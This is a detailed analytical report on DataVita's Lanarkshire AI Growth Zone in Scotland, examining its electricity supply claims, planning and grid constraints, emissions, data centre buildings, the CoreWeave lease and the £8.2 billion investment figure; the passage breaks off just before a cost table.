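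The British Industrial Competitiveness Scheme, a similar scheme for manufacturers, was much further along. According to Business Wales' *British Industrial Competitiveness Scheme consultation*, it will also exempt companies from some electricity levies from April 2027, and the government was already consulting on the detailed regulations that spring, with a deadline of 14 May.

In October the Treasury published a policy paper, *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026), with "Lower electricity bills" as the first of its five headings. On 6 December, less than four months before the zone discount was due to begin, the Scottish Greens still described it as something the government was "proposing". A late start would cost DataVita little at first, since most of the campus has not been built, but the company cannot calculate exactly how much the discount is worth until the rules are final.

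### Which benefits stop at the border

The rest of the package is uneven. DSIT wrote the parts on devolved matters mostly for England.

| Measure | In English zones | In Lanarkshire |
|---|---|---|
| National planning policy favouring AI data centres | Yes | No |
| Faster national consent for the largest projects | Yes | No |
| Ministers protecting land or taking over decisions | Yes | No |
| Council keeps all growth in business rates for 25 years | Yes | No |
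| New AI courses and technical colleges | Yes | No |
| Up to £5 million for local AI adoption | Yes | Yes |
| Delivery Unit, account manager and taskforce | Yes | Yes |
| Possible finance from UK public bodies | Yes | Yes |

Faster planning is probably the biggest benefit the site misses by being in Scotland. DSIT wanted to cut the time for national consent in England from 18 months to 12. It also planned a National Policy Statement to establish the national need for data centres, so that each developer would not have to argue it again. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Draft National Policy Statement for Data Centres* (2026), published for comment in October, applies only to England. In its article on Lanarkshire, CMS listed land protection as an advantage for investors, but DSIT had limited that measure to England too. For Scotland, DSIT offered only to work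 with the devolved administrations on reducing planning barriers.

North Lanarkshire Council also misses out on the business rates deal that DSIT's package gives English councils, because rates in Scotland are a matter for the Scottish Government. From April 2027, English councils with zones are to keep all the growth in business rates, a tax on commercial property, from those zones. DSIT estimated this at £5 million to £10 million a year for each completed site, or £125 million to £250 million if a site paid that much for the full 25 years. Foxglove's Donald Campbell warned that national services could bear the cost of letting councils keep this revenue, EconoTimes reported in *UK AI Taskforce Seeks Business-Rate Incentives for Data Center Hosts* (2026).

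The £5 million does reach Lanarkshire, but it is a small sum with a fairly narrow purpose. DSIT described it as "up to an initial £5 million" for each zone, to help local organisations adopt AI, support research and build up technology start-ups. The UK Parliament's *Delivering AI Growth Zones* (2025), the ministerial statement made that day, described it more generously as "an initial £5 million per site to benefit local communities", though it is not meant for village halls or household bills. By DSIT's estimate, the electricity discount for a full-size site would be worth 16 times that sum every year.

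Official help should be worth more to DataVita than the grant. DSIT promised each zone an account manager and a taskforce where the developer, utilities and officials would solve problems together. A separate strand would cover benefits for local people. The Delivery Unit responsible for this help was due to launch formally in January 2026, the month DSIT named Lanarkshire a zone. In April, three months before DSIT was broken up, Narayan still wrote that the department "will set up" the unit.

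Public finance has progressed faster. DSIT said only that the National Wealth Fund, a state-owned investor, and UK Export Finance, the government's export credit agency, were ready to explore viable projects in the zones. By August 2026 DataVita had its £300 million loan package, part of which was covered by a financial guarantee.

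## Where the electricity is to come from

In January 2026 the UK government said the Lanarkshire zone would run on its own wind and solar power, but by August it was describing the zone as a large customer of the Scottish grid.

In January, the UK government wrote in its press release that the zone's energy "will be drawn from on-site renewables", and DataVita planned to generate more than 500 MW on site within four years. In a statement to the UK Parliament that day, Narayan also described "on-site renewable energy" powering up to 500 MW of computing. When the UK government announced DataVita's loan package on 18 August, it did not mention on-site generation and wrote that renewables would "overwhelmingly" meet the site's needs "thanks to Scotland's low-carbon energy mix".

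The Scottish National Investment Bank, one of the lenders, likewise cited a connection to "Scotland's low-carbon energy mix" for the two data centres funded by the loan. DataVita used a third description when it applied for permission to build DV4. Scottish Construction Now reported that the building would run on 100% renewable electricity "backed by certificated Scottish generation", but did not mention a private wire.

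These descriptions could all be true of different buildings at different times. The first data centres could use the grid while DataVita develops wind and solar farms for the later ones. But the August sentence was about the whole site. A data centre that uses the grid pays a different price for electricity, waits for a different kind of permission and causes different emissions from one with its own wind farm.

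### On site, by private wire or through the grid

On-site generation means panels or turbines on the customer's own premises that mainly or entirely supply those premises, as in Welsh Government's *Connecting on-site generation to the grid*. A private wire can connect a customer to a wind farm on someone else's land several kilometres away. In January, DataVita planned to use private wires, according to FutureScot's *Lanarkshire chosen for AI Growth Zone status by UK Government*. The government's wording was loose from the start. It called the same power "on-site", although its press release also described the wind and solar land as "in striking distance".

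Private wires are attractive mainly because the power avoids most grid charges and levies. This saving lets the customer pay less than the retail price and the generator earn more than the wholesale price, according to the Welsh Government Energy Service's *Private wire best practice guide* (2022).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a wind farm can sell its power on the wholesale market for £75/MWh, and that a data centre pays £180/MWh for grid power, including charges and levies. If they agree on £110/MWh over a private wire, the wind farm earns £35 more per MWh and the data centre pays £70 less. The cost of the cable has to come out of these gains. Scottish Renewables, the industry body, gives the same financial motive for such deals. The Welsh Government Energy Service warned that future rule changes could shrink the savings.

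FutureScot reported that DataVita promised power at under 10p per kilowatt-hour (£100/MWh). The Scottish Greens' estimate of £900 million a year for a 500 MW data centre works out at about £205/MWh. The Greens oppose the project's electricity discount and may have chosen a high price, but the gap shows how much DataVita's economics could depend on the private wires.

A grid connection supplies power from whichever generators are running, so a customer that wants to claim renewable supply also needs a contract or a certificate. Under a power purchase agreement (PPA), the customer buys a particular generator's output at a set price, often for many years. The electricity can come over a private wire or through the grid. A long PPA can help a developer borrow the money for a new wind farm, because the lender knows somebody will buy the power.

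Certificates are weaker. A generator receives one for each unit of renewable electricity it produces and can sell it to a customer, who uses it to label the same amount of consumption as renewable. Most buyers match certificates to consumption over a whole year. A data centre that uses 4.38 million MWh in a year and holds certificates for the same amount is "100% renewable" on this basis, even if gas-fired power stations supplied it on every still night.

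Hourly matching is stricter than annual matching because renewable electricity has to be generated in the same hour it is used. Arka Chanda, of the Centre for Economic Transition Expertise at the London School of Economics, recommended it to MPs in July 2026, in evidence to the Environmental Audit Committee's *Risks and opportunities to the sustainability of data centres in the UK* (2026). Chanda said some renewable credits last up to 16 months, so a windy day in one winter can cover a still one in the next. Hourly matching also gives operators a reason to install batteries. DataVita's phrase about "certificated" generation for DV4 doesn't specify the method, but it sounds like annual matching.

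Few British data centres get much of their electricity through direct supply. VIRTUS, which described itself to the committee as the UK's largest operator, has nearly 225 MW of computing capacity across 13 sites and gets 17% of its energy through a power purchase agreement, mostly from wind. Its chief executive, Adam Eaton, said that most of its customers prefer a grid connection to having generators on their own side of the meter. DataVita proposes to supply a site with more than twice VIRTUS's total capacity, and to provide a much larger share of the electricity directly.

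### What 800 MW of wind and 400 MW of solar would produce

DataVita plans 800 MW of wind and 400 MW of solar, figures that Prolific North's *£8.2bn Scottish datacentre development running out of steam?* repeated in July. Their combined maximum of 1,200 MW is well above the 500 MW that the data centres would use.

A generator's capacity factor is its average output as a share of its maximum. Over a year, British onshore wind farms have capacity factors of roughly 27% and solar farms roughly 10%. On those assumptions, the wind farms would average 216 MW (800 × 0.27) and the solar farms 40 MW (400 × 0.10). The total of 256 MW is 51% of the steady 500 MW the site would use at full power. Over a year, the farms would generate about 2.24 million MWh, and the site would use 4.38 million MWh at full power.

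APRS, a charity that campaigns against large data centres, also estimated that DataVita's renewables would deliver half the energy required. It opposes the project, but the arithmetic supports its estimate.

The result changes little with different assumptions. New turbines on a windy hill can exceed 27%, and the table includes a generous case.

| Generators | Capacity factors (wind, solar) | Average output | Share of 500 MW |
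|---|---|---|---|
| 800 MW wind, 400 MW solar | 27%, 10% | 256 MW | 51% |
| 800 MW wind, 400 MW solar | 35%, 11% | 324 MW | 65% |
| 500 MW in the same proportions | 27%, 10% | 107 MW | 21% |
| 1,700 MW wind, 400 MW solar | 27%, 10% | about 500 MW | 100% |

The third row shows the government's January promise of 500 MW of on-site power within four years, assuming that meant maximum output. This would meet about a fifth of the demand. If ministers meant an average of 500 MW, DataVita would need more than twice as much wind capacity as it has proposed.

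At an average load of 76%, which DSIT may have assumed when it estimated the electricity discount, the site would use 380 MW, and the planned wind and solar farms would generate about two-thirds as much electricity as it used. If the 500 MW covers only the computers and cooling needs additional power, the share falls to about 45%.

Even the 51% is too high, because the data centres could not use all of the output as it was generated. Suppose, with invented but plausible numbers, that the wind and solar farms together produce 800 MW for 15% of the year, 300 MW for 35% and 62 MW for the other half. The average is still 256 MW, but in the windiest hours the data centres use only 500 MW and the other 300 MW has to go to a battery or the grid. Without batteries, the private wires would supply an average of 211 MW, or 42% of what the site needs.

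In this example, the site exports an average of 45 MW over the year and imports 289 MW. FutureScot reported that DataVita called its system "grid positive" because it would export surplus power. It would do so on windy days, but over a whole year it would import far more than it exported.

The shortfall also makes it harder for DataVita to keep its promise of electricity at under 10p per kilowatt-hour. If half the power cost £100/MWh over the private wires and the rest cost the £205/MWh that the Greens' figure implies, the average would be about £150/MWh, or 15p per kilowatt-hour. The planned discount on grid power would reduce that to about 14p. DataVita could still get under 10p with much cheaper wind power or a better grid price, but it hasn't published the calculation.

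### Windless days and what batteries can cover

Chanda told the Environmental Audit Committee that it would be hard to power a data centre, which runs day and night, all year with wind, solar and batteries, largely because of seasonal differences. Solar farms in Scotland produce little in December, and a spell of high pressure in winter can leave turbines across the country nearly still for days.

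The planned 2,400 MWh of batteries would run a 500 MW site on their own for 4.8 hours, or slightly less after losses. With 300 MW of spare wind power, they would take about eight hours to charge.

If the wind and solar farms produced only 50 MW over five still days, the site would be 450 MW short for 120 hours, a total of 54,000 MWh. DataVita would need more than 22 times the planned battery capacity to cover that shortfall, and most of the batteries would sit idle for the rest of the year.

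Batteries of the planned size are better suited to short gaps. They can store midday solar power for the evening, cover a lull of a few hours or let the site stop drawing from the grid when the network is under strain. Tone Langengen, who works on energy policy at the Tony Blair Institute, told the committee that a data centre running on the grid 100% of the time "does not really help" a system with variable wind, but that one with its own generators or batteries could help. Langengen expected such flexible sites to lower other customers' bills. The Lanarkshire batteries could therefore help DataVita negotiate a grid connection, though they can't replace one.

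DataVita could also run less computing on still days. AI training jobs can sometimes wait, but customers using a model expect an answer at once, and idle GPUs are expensive. DataVita's public plan doesn't include cutting computing on still days or building a gas power station, the usual way for a data centre to supply itself through a long still spell.

### The land the wind farms would need

The government puts the growth zone's area at 9,000 acres (about 36 square kilometres), which is smaller than Whitelee, the UK's largest onshore wind farm, south of Glasgow. According to Prolific North, Whitelee is half the size of Bristol, and DataVita plans more than one and a half times Whitelee's wind capacity. Bristol covers about 110 square kilometres, so Whitelee takes up roughly 55, about one and a half times the area of the entire zone.

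At the same spacing, 800 MW of turbines would need about 80 square kilometres. The 400 MW of solar farms would add between 3 and 6 square kilometres, at a typical two to four acres per megawatt. The total is about 85 square kilometres, which is somewhat below the 100 that APRS calculated and more than twice the size of the zone.

If DataVita covered all 9,000 acres with wind turbines spaced as they are at Whitelee, the turbines would have a capacity of about 350 MW. Their average output would be about 95 MW, less than a fifth of what the data centres need.

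Most of a wind farm is empty space, so the 80 square kilometres could still have other uses. Sheep can graze between the turbines, and solar panels or batteries can share some of the ground. DataVita would still need agreements with the landowners, and the turbines would have to stand well away from homes, which is harder in a former mining district full of villages than on the moor at Whitelee.

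Most of the wind power would therefore have to come from outside the zone, over long private wires that cross other people's land. HFD holds options on land in South Lanarkshire, which might provide some of the space. The planned total of 800 MW is not absurd for central Scotland as a whole, but it isn't "on-site" in any ordinary sense.

### The July 2026 investigation

The Guardian reported in early July 2026 that it had found little evidence that the developers could deliver the 800 MW of wind and 400 MW of solar. It had obtained internal correspondence through a freedom of information request.

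In a February letter to Danny Quinn, DataVita's managing director, Scotland's first minister John Swinney acknowledged that "power provision remains a key issue", according to Morning Star's *Renewables case for AI data centres built on 'bunk'*. He promised that his government would keep working with the UK government and others "to secure timely grid connections" so that the development could go ahead quickly.

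Prolific North took the correspondence to mean that the government and the developers privately accepted that the site would be unable to power itself, while publicly promising that it would. Swinney's letter doesn't quite establish this. He wrote about a problem with power and the need for grid connections, but a site with its own wind farms would also need a grid connection, and CMS had described one as part of the plan when the zone was announced.

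The letter is still hard to reconcile with the January press release. The word "remains" suggests that both men already knew about the problem, and Swinney was writing within about a month of the announcement. His proposed remedy was the grid, which the UK government had not mentioned in its account of the site's energy. However, the UK government had made the promise about on-site renewables, and a letter from the Scottish first minister is not evidence of what ministers in London knew on the day of the announcement.

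According to the Morning Star, DataVita replied that its strategy rested on "new renewable generation, private-wire infrastructure and intelligent connection to Scotland's electricity system". The reply includes every part of the January plan but gives no amounts or dates. It also mentions a grid connection alongside the private wires.

In its reply, the UK government said little about the wind and solar farms. A spokesperson said that the whole government was "determined to create the right conditions for investment" in AI and data centres, and that Lanarkshire would be the first growth zone "to see hardware rolled out". Prolific North reported that the government also told The Guardian that the site would connect to the national grid and that renewables would still "overwhelmingly" meet its needs. The August press release also used the word "overwhelmingly", so the new official wording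 seems to date from the government's answer to the investigation, or from shortly before it.

The word "bunk" in the Morning Star's headline came from an analyst at an engineering consultancy who had advised several growth zone projects. The analyst said the figures for "many schemes" were "at best indicative, and at worst complete bunk". That is a serious criticism of how officials check proposals, but it isn't a finding about Lanarkshire in particular. The Morning Star also wrongly gave the site's needs as one gigawatt, which is the capacity of the planned renewables and batteries. The data centres would use about half that.

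DataVita's application for zone status might settle the matter. The Scottish Government withheld it partly because it contained material relevant to "infrastructure planning".

### The grid connection, and what DataVita has applied for

Neither the January nor the August press release gives the size of the campus's grid connection or the year it would start. DataVita's existing building, DV1, already has a supply. The expansion of DV1 and DV3, the new building next door, will evidently rely on the grid too, since the Scottish National Investment Bank describes no other source of power for them.

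Quinn said in August that "every megawatt is contracted" for this first phase. The remark more likely refers to the customer's lease than to the electricity supply, because the bank reported that CoreWeave had leased the full capacity of both buildings.

Prolific North reported that a new development must wait eight to ten years for a grid connection, which from 2026 would mean 2034 to 2036. DSIT hoped its measures for growth zones would bring power forward by up to five years. With the full five years, the connection could come between about 2029 and 2031. The zone's target is 2030, so there is very little slack.

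Even with priority in the queue, a large connection needs transformers, switchgear and high-voltage cable, and manufacturers have long order books. Wood Mackenzie, a research company, estimates that buyers wait an average of 128 weeks for a transformer, according to Data Centre Magazine's *What is CoreWeave and DataVita's AI Data Centre Challenge?*. Some orders take more than four years, and prices have risen 77% since 2019. A transformer ordered in December 2026 would arrive in about May 2029 if the wait were average, and at the end of 2030 or later if it were among the longest.

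DataVita would also compete for this equipment with the companies that build the grid. SP Energy Networks has begun a £12 billion programme in central and southern Scotland that includes 12 major substations. Shilpika Gautam, who runs the energy infrastructure company Opna, told the magazine that manufacturers serve such bulk buyers first, and that a single data centre with a one-off order goes "to the back of a four-year book". Gautam works in this market and has an interest in stressing the problem, but the argument is sound. DataVita could avoid some of the delay if it has already placed its orders. It would also need much of the same equipment for large wind farms.

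The known planning applications are for data centres. APRS's *Data centre map* (2026), which the charity updated on 13 August, lists two projects at Chapelhall, DV4 and DV6, as parts of the 500 MW growth zone. Both are data centres, although their developer is called HFD Renewables NL. APRS put DV4 at 100 to 125 MW and had no figure for DV6, which was at an earlier stage. DataVita has since applied for permission in principle for DV4.

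The map covers only data centres, so it can't show whether DataVita or HFD has applied to build a wind farm, a solar farm or a battery site. In Scotland, applications for onshore wind and solar projects above 50 MW go to the Scottish ministers rather than the local council, and a plan for 800 MW of wind would almost certainly involve several of them. Neither of the government's announcements mentions any such application. The £300 million loan package covers the expansion of DV1 and the construction of DV3, not electricity generation.

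Time is short for the wind and solar farms as well. Chanda told the Environmental Audit Committee that a data centre takes 12 to 24 months to build and new generating capacity takes about three years. For DataVita to have more than 500 MW of on-site power by January 2030, as the government announced, construction would have to start around the beginning of 2027. That leaves ministers almost no time to consider an application, which DataVita has not yet submitted but may already be preparing.

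### What grid power means for emissions

DataVita promised in January that its electricity would cause less than 5 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour, 97% below the average for London's grid, FutureScot reported. At full load, that would be at most 22,000 tonnes a year. About half of the campus's power would come from the grid, so DataVita could keep this promise only if the grid power were also almost carbon-free, or if it used certificates to count it that way.

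Scotland's electricity has low average carbon emissions per unit because much of it comes from wind, hydroelectric and nuclear power. But that average is based on existing demand. On a still night, other power stations would have to supply the extra 500 MW, and in Great Britain these are often gas-fired.

On a windy night the data centres could use surplus wind power and would add almost nothing to emissions. The surplus is large. Scottish wind farms received about £343 million in 2025 for reducing their output, according to figures from the analysts Montel in Data Centre Magazine. The data centres' overall effect on emissions therefore depends on how often there is surplus wind power and how many other data centres in Scotland are trying to use it.

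The planned wind and solar farms would leave the site about 2.14 million MWh short each year. If gas-fired stations supplied all of that, at about 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per MWh, they would emit around 850,000 tonnes a year. If DataVita built no wind or solar farms and gas supplied the whole site, emissions would be about 1.75 million tonnes. Because some of the grid power would be surplus wind and the gas share should fall as Britain builds more renewables, actual emissions should be well below either figure, though they would still be far above 22,000 tonnes.

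Building the private-wire wind farms matters for emissions, even if they can't run the site alone, because they would add renewable generation that might not otherwise exist. Buying certificates from existing Scottish wind farms would mostly change who can claim their power.

Alternatives to the grid can produce much higher emissions. Barry Gardiner, a Labour member of the Environmental Audit Committee, told witnesses that ministers had just approved a data centre in Bedfordshire that would run entirely on gas and emit 3 million tonnes a year. Chanda expected about 30% of data centres to generate some of their own power, mostly from gas in the near term, and said that connecting them to the grid would greatly reduce their emissions. Given these alternatives, drawing Lanarkshire's missing power from the Scottish grid is a reasonable second best.

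Langengen also argued that a data centre in the UK causes 43% fewer emissions a year than one in the United States and 31% fewer than one in Germany. If the computing will happen anyway, Britain is a comparatively good place for it. Gardiner objected that the emissions would still count towards Britain's own climate targets. Both are right, and the Lanarkshire site's effect on global emissions depends partly on where CoreWeave would otherwise have put its chips.

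Chanda's centre estimated that data centres could account for up to 8% of UK emissions in 2035 if their total capacity reached about 20 GW. A 500 MW campus in Lanarkshire would be a fortieth of that capacity and, on the same assumptions, would account for about 0.2% of UK emissions.

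## The data centres being built and their customer

DataVita runs one data centre at Chapelhall (DV1), is building another next door (DV3) and has applied for permission to build a third (DV4). DV2 is a small site in the basement of a Glasgow office block, outside the zone.

| Building | Capacity | State in late 2026 | Expected completion | Tenant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DV1 | 24 MW | Open since 2016 | Complete | Existing customers; CoreWeave's lease also covers DV1 |
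| DV1 expansion | 16 MW more | Work under way | End of 2026, according to DataVita | CoreWeave |
| DV3 | Not published | Under construction | Summer 2027 | CoreWeave |
| DV4 | About 120 MW | Awaiting planning permission | 2029 at the earliest | None announced |

### DV1 and DV3

DV1 has four data halls and room for 2,000 racks, the tall cabinets that hold the computers, according to Gardiner & Theobald's *DV1 Chapelhall*. Its capacity is 24 MW. New Project Media's *DataVita receives approval from North Lanarkshire Council for DV3 data centre plans* reported in December 2025 that DataVita had permission to raise this to 40 MW. Data Center Map's *DataVita DV1* lists 24 MW as live and 40 MW for the fully built-out site, though some articles give 40 MW as the current capacity.

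The expansion would mostly add power and cooling, since DV1 already has plenty of floor space. Spread over 2,000 racks, 24 MW would give each rack 12 kilowatts. AI racks need far more, and Baxtel's directory page *DataVita* lists DV1's limit as over 130 kilowatts per rack with liquid cooling. At 130 kilowatts each, the extra 16 MW would supply only about 120 racks. DataVita's January 2025 application was therefore for a new external building for plant equipment.

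Quinn said on 18 August that work was "well advanced on site" and that "the first facility completes this year". He must have meant the DV1 expansion, because Baxtel gives summer 2027 as the target for DV3. DataVita does not appear to have announced completion by early December, though it could still finish by the end of the year or may have finished without publicity. Even a completed building might not yet have CoreWeave's computers running in it. The UK government said in August only that the site was "on track to be among the first" growth zones to have advanced chips installed.

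DV3 will be a three-storey building on 4.4 acres of cleared industrial land on York Road. North Lanarkshire Council approved it in a letter dated 8 January 2026, three weeks before the site became a growth zone. DataVita has not published the building's capacity, but its cost allows a rough estimate. DataVita expects to spend £849.6 million on DV4, or about £7 million per megawatt. At that price, the £300 million loan package would pay for about 42 MW, with 16 MW for the DV1 expansion and 26 MW for DV3. Loans rarely cover the whole cost of a building, and if they covered 70% here, DV3 would have about 45 MW. A range of 25 to 45 MW seems reasonable, although the true figure could be outside it.

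### DV4

DV4 would be about half a kilometre from DV1, on land at Lancaster Avenue. Public Notice Portal's *Chapelhall, Lanarkshire* (2026) names the applicant as HFD Renewables Ltd, a company in DataVita's parent group. DataVita announced the application at the start of September. Data Centre Review's *DataVita submits £850m DV4 plans in Scotland’s first AI Growth Zone* reports that DataVita is aiming for 120 MW, which would make DV4 three times the size of the expanded DV1.

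The building would be up to 26 metres high. Project Scotland's *DataVita submits plans for new data centre at Chapelhall* (2026) reported that, after consulting residents, DataVita lowered the height from the 30 metres it first proposed and moved the noisy plant to the south side, away from homes.

Salivio (2026) reported in *DataVita seeks approval for third Chapelhall data centre* that DV4 would also have backup generators, which would burn hydrotreated vegetable oil, a diesel substitute, under a permit from the Scottish Environment Protection Agency. DataVita modelled the air pollution from every generator at DV1, DV3 and DV4 running together for 72 hours. By comparison, it says that Chapelhall has not had a grid power cut in more than ten years, and that DV1's generators have run for only one unplanned hour in that time.

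Data Centre Review estimated that DV4 could be operating by 2029 if the council approved it around the turn of the year and building began soon after. That is optimistic, because DataVita has applied only for permission in principle and would still need the council to approve the detailed design. DataVita also has not named a customer for the building.

### How much of the 500 MW this adds up to

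| Stage | Capacity | Share of 500 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Operating | 24 MW | 5% |
| Financed and being built | About 40 to 60 MW | 8–12% |
| Applied for | About 120 MW | 24% |
| The rest | About 295 to 315 MW | 59–63% |

The data centres DataVita has built, financed or applied for would provide about 185 to 205 MW, roughly two-fifths of the 500 MW total. This assumes that DV1's original 24 MW counts towards the total, which DataVita has not made clear. The rest would take another two and a half buildings the size of DV4. DV6, the other Chapelhall project on the APRS map, could be one of them, but it has no published capacity. DataVita had not set a timescale for reaching 500 MW when the zone was announced, according to BeBeez's *New AI Growth Zone in North Lanarkshire, Scotland, could unlock 500MW* (2026), a repost of an article by the trade publication Data Centre Dynamics.

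Data Centre Review's *Lanarkshire becomes Scotland’s first AI Growth Zone, UK’s fifth* described the plan announced in January as "100MW of AI-ready data centre capacity", over 1 GW of private-wire renewables and innovation parks. Peck's *DataVita’s North Lanarkshire site named AI Growth Zone* listed the same three components in nearly the same words, but gave the data centre capacity as 500 MW. The minister's statement to Parliament and DataVita's own account also gave 500 MW, so the 100 MW figure is almost certainly a mistake.

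The figures on the zone's own website are harder to explain. BeBeez reported that it listed 250 MW for hyperscale customers, 100 MW for businesses and 40 MW for research and innovation bodies, which adds up to 390 MW. The website may have counted only the power used by the computers. At DV4's efficiency target, computers drawing 390 MW would need about 488 MW in total, which is close to 500 MW. But this may be a coincidence, and the website may describe a different version of the plan.

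The 40 MW for research is the only part of the plan set aside for users who might not be able to pay commercial prices, and none of the buildings under construction is for those users.

### CoreWeave and its 15-year lease

CoreWeave buys Nvidia's GPUs in large numbers, installs them in data centres and rents out the computing power. Its customers include many of the leading AI labs. A lab that needs thousands of GPUs can rent them from CoreWeave without buying the chips or finding a building with enough electricity.

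At Chapelhall, DataVita provides the space, power and cooling, and CoreWeave supplies the computers. BeBeez reported in 2025 that these would use Nvidia's Grace Blackwell Ultra GPUs. The £1.5 billion that CoreWeave has committed to the zone therefore seems to be mainly for equipment, while the loan package pays for the buildings. In *CoreWeave*, a written answer to an MP, Narayan (2026) described the investment as "deploying cutting-edge semiconductors at DataVita's data centre campus".

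The lease runs for 15 years and covers the full capacity of DV1 and DV3, according to the National Wealth Fund's *DataVita secures £300 million for data centre rollout* (2026). This seems unlikely to be literally true of DV1, because DataVita still has to house its public-sector customers and its only other data centre, in Glasgow, has 1 MW. The lease may cover just the new capacity at DV1, or DataVita may be planning to move its existing customers. The public documents do not make clear which is the case, so the amount CoreWeave is renting is uncertain by up to 24 MW.

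A long lease to one company lets DataVita know its income before it finishes the buildings and borrow against that income. DataVita also doesn't have to find dozens of smaller customers.

DataVita's new buildings now depend on CoreWeave's ability to pay until the early 2040s. CoreWeave will probably have to replace its GPUs at least once in that time, and perhaps twice, so it needs AI companies to keep renting from it through several generations of chips. A columnist at The Information wrote that CoreWeave had looked like "AI’s riskiest play" a year earlier, though Oracle, SoftBank and then the British company Nscale had since taken that title. The columnist was ranking companies by reputation rather than finances, but the ranking shows that the risk of CoreWeave failing to pay is plausible.

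If CoreWeave failed on its own, because of bad management or too much debt, DataVita could probably find another tenant quite easily, because buildings with power and liquid cooling are scarce. A general fall in demand for AI computing would be more worrying, because it would hurt CoreWeave and its potential replacements at the same time. DataVita would then have expensive, specialised buildings and no tenant willing to pay the old rent. Taxpayers share some of this risk, because the National Wealth Fund has guaranteed part of the loans.

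DataVita could reduce its dependence on CoreWeave by letting DV4 to another customer. If CoreWeave took that building too, it would be the main customer for a campus of around 200 MW.

### What is "sovereign" about it

The National Wealth Fund said its support would strengthen "the UK's sovereign AI capability". Quinn said the UK needed AI capability "built here and run here". Neither defined the word "sovereign", which can refer to where the computers are, who owns them, who can use them or whose laws apply to them.

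The claim is sound as far as location goes. The buildings are in Scotland, a Scottish company owns and runs them, and British courts and regulators have authority over what happens there. In an international crisis, the UK would be better placed with GPUs in Lanarkshire than with none.

It is much weaker on ownership and use. CoreWeave is an American company using American-designed GPUs. It decides which customers get the computing, and the announcements contain no mention of capacity reserved for the British government, universities or companies. An AI lab in San Francisco could rent all of it. British users could rent it too, but they can already rent GPUs in other countries.

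Under the CLOUD Act, a US law of 2018, American authorities can order a US company such as CoreWeave to hand over data it controls, even when the data is held abroad, including in Lanarkshire. The risk to customers depends on how much of their data CoreWeave can read. A customer that encrypts its data and keeps the keys is better protected, though data usually has to be decrypted while a computer is processing it.

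The word "sovereign" fits DataVita's older business better than it fits the CoreWeave deal. The older business stores data and runs software for Scottish public bodies on systems that DataVita operates itself, without an American cloud company in between. The official announcement used "sovereign" for both, which makes the new buildings sound more British than they are. For the CoreWeave deal to be sovereign in a similar sense, the government would need some right to the computing, such as a reserved share or priority in an emergency. The government hasn't announced such a right, though it may have negotiated one privately.

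### Cooling and water

In a closed-loop system, pumps circulate the same liquid between the computers, where it absorbs heat, and outdoor coolers, where fans blow air over the pipes. An evaporative system cools by letting some of its water evaporate, so the operator has to keep adding more.

DV4 would use a sealed cooling loop without evaporation, and DataVita aims to use at most 0.05 litres of water per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, if the whole 120 MW ran constantly, it would use about 53 million litres a year, or 144,000 litres a day, roughly what 800 to 1,000 people use at home. Evaporative systems commonly need one to two litres per kilowatt-hour, 20 to 40 times as much. At DV4's target rate, a 500 MW campus would use about 219 million litres a year.

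That is low for a site of this size, and water looks like one of the less serious objections to the project. DataVita's January description of "near-zero water consumption" was fair by comparison with other data centres, but a bit generous for 219 million litres. The figure is a target for a building that does not exist yet, and DataVita has not published an equivalent for DV1 or DV3. The figure also excludes the water that power stations use to generate the electricity.

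Scotland's cool weather is a better explanation for DV4's low target for power usage effectiveness than the sealed loop, which Data Centre Review suggested was the likely reason. Cooling without evaporation usually uses more electricity, because fans and chillers have to work harder on warm days.

DV4's target of "below 1.25" is less ambitious than the 1.15 that DataVita promised for the zone in January. If the 120 MW is the building's total supply, a ratio of 1.25 would leave 96 MW for computers and 1.15 would leave 104 MW. DV4 may well do better than its target, which Project Scotland described as ahead of the European benchmark for cool climates.

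### Heat for the hospital

The idea of heating University Hospital Monklands has become slightly more definite since January, when the government said reusing the data centres' heat would be "explored". DataVita now says it will build heat recovery into DV4 from the first day. It is also in talks with the new Monklands hospital, which will replace the existing one, and with BioCity, a neighbouring science campus, but has not announced an agreement with either. The hospital has not committed to taking any heat.

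The technical difficulty is that water typically leaves a data centre's cooling system at 30 to 50°C, while a hospital has to store its hot water at about 60°C to prevent Legionella bacteria from growing. A heat pump can make up the difference, but it uses electricity, and someone has to pay for it and for the insulated pipe between the sites. The hospital would also need another source of heat for times when the data centre was shut or running at low load.

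Such schemes can work. Scottish Enterprise's *Data Centre Waste Heat*, a review by the engineering firm AECOM, includes a case study of Fjernvarme Fyn, a Danish heating company that takes heat from a Meta data centre. But Fjernvarme Fyn already had a citywide network of pipes, which makes it much easier to find a use for the heat.

Even a successful deal at Monklands would use only a small part of DV4's heat. At full load, DV4's computers would give off around 96 MW of heat all year round, while a large hospital typically needs only a few megawatts. DataVita is also studying a community greenhouse that residents suggested, which would need even less. Unless someone builds a heat network for homes in Airdrie and the nearby villages, nearly all the heat will go into the air.

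### The innovation parks and Dell

DataVita's January plan also included "innovation parks" with laboratories, robotics research facilities and advanced manufacturing units. DataVita hopes that companies and researchers will want to be close to so much AI computing. It also promised a venture fund for Scottish start-ups.

Closeness to the computers will probably not attract many AI companies. A signal travels from Chapelhall to London and back in roughly a hundredth of a second, so a company in Glasgow or London could rent the same GPUs with almost no difference in performance. A park could still succeed because of cheap space, good staff, useful neighbours or discounted computing, but DataVita has not announced any discount.

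Dell is the first well-known company to sign up. Its Scottish team will move to Mercury House, in what the UK government calls Lanarkshire's AI Innovation Park. The government said this would create "high-skilled jobs", but Steve Young, Dell's UK managing director, spoke only of "our Scottish team moving to Lanarkshire", which sounds like existing staff changing offices. Neither said how many people were involved or when the move would happen. Lanarkshire benefits either way, but if the staff already work elsewhere in Scotland, most of the benefit comes at the expense of another Scottish town.

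## The £8.2 billion and the £300 million loan package

The £8.2 billion is DataVita's own estimate of how much private companies will spend on the growth zone. By early December 2026 the company had announced loans of about £300 million, or 3.7% of that sum.

The UK government described the £8.2 billion as "committed", which means that somebody has promised to spend it. The other descriptions don't imply such a promise. Narayan used the phrase "crowd in", and CMS reported that ministers expected the zone to attract the money. In another article, CMS wrote that the designation was "expected to unlock" it.

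The UK government was still using the stronger word in May 2026, when Baroness Lloyd of Effra wrote in a House of Lords answer that over £28 billion "has been committed" to the five zones, a total that includes Lanarkshire.

### What the £8.2 billion might include

DataVita has not published a breakdown, though the application that the Scottish Government withheld may contain one.

The parts of the plan DataVita has described are enough for a rough cost estimate. The table uses DV4's cost of about £7 million per megawatt for the buildings. The wind, solar and battery costs are round numbers, roughly typical for Britain, and could easily be a quarter too high or too low.

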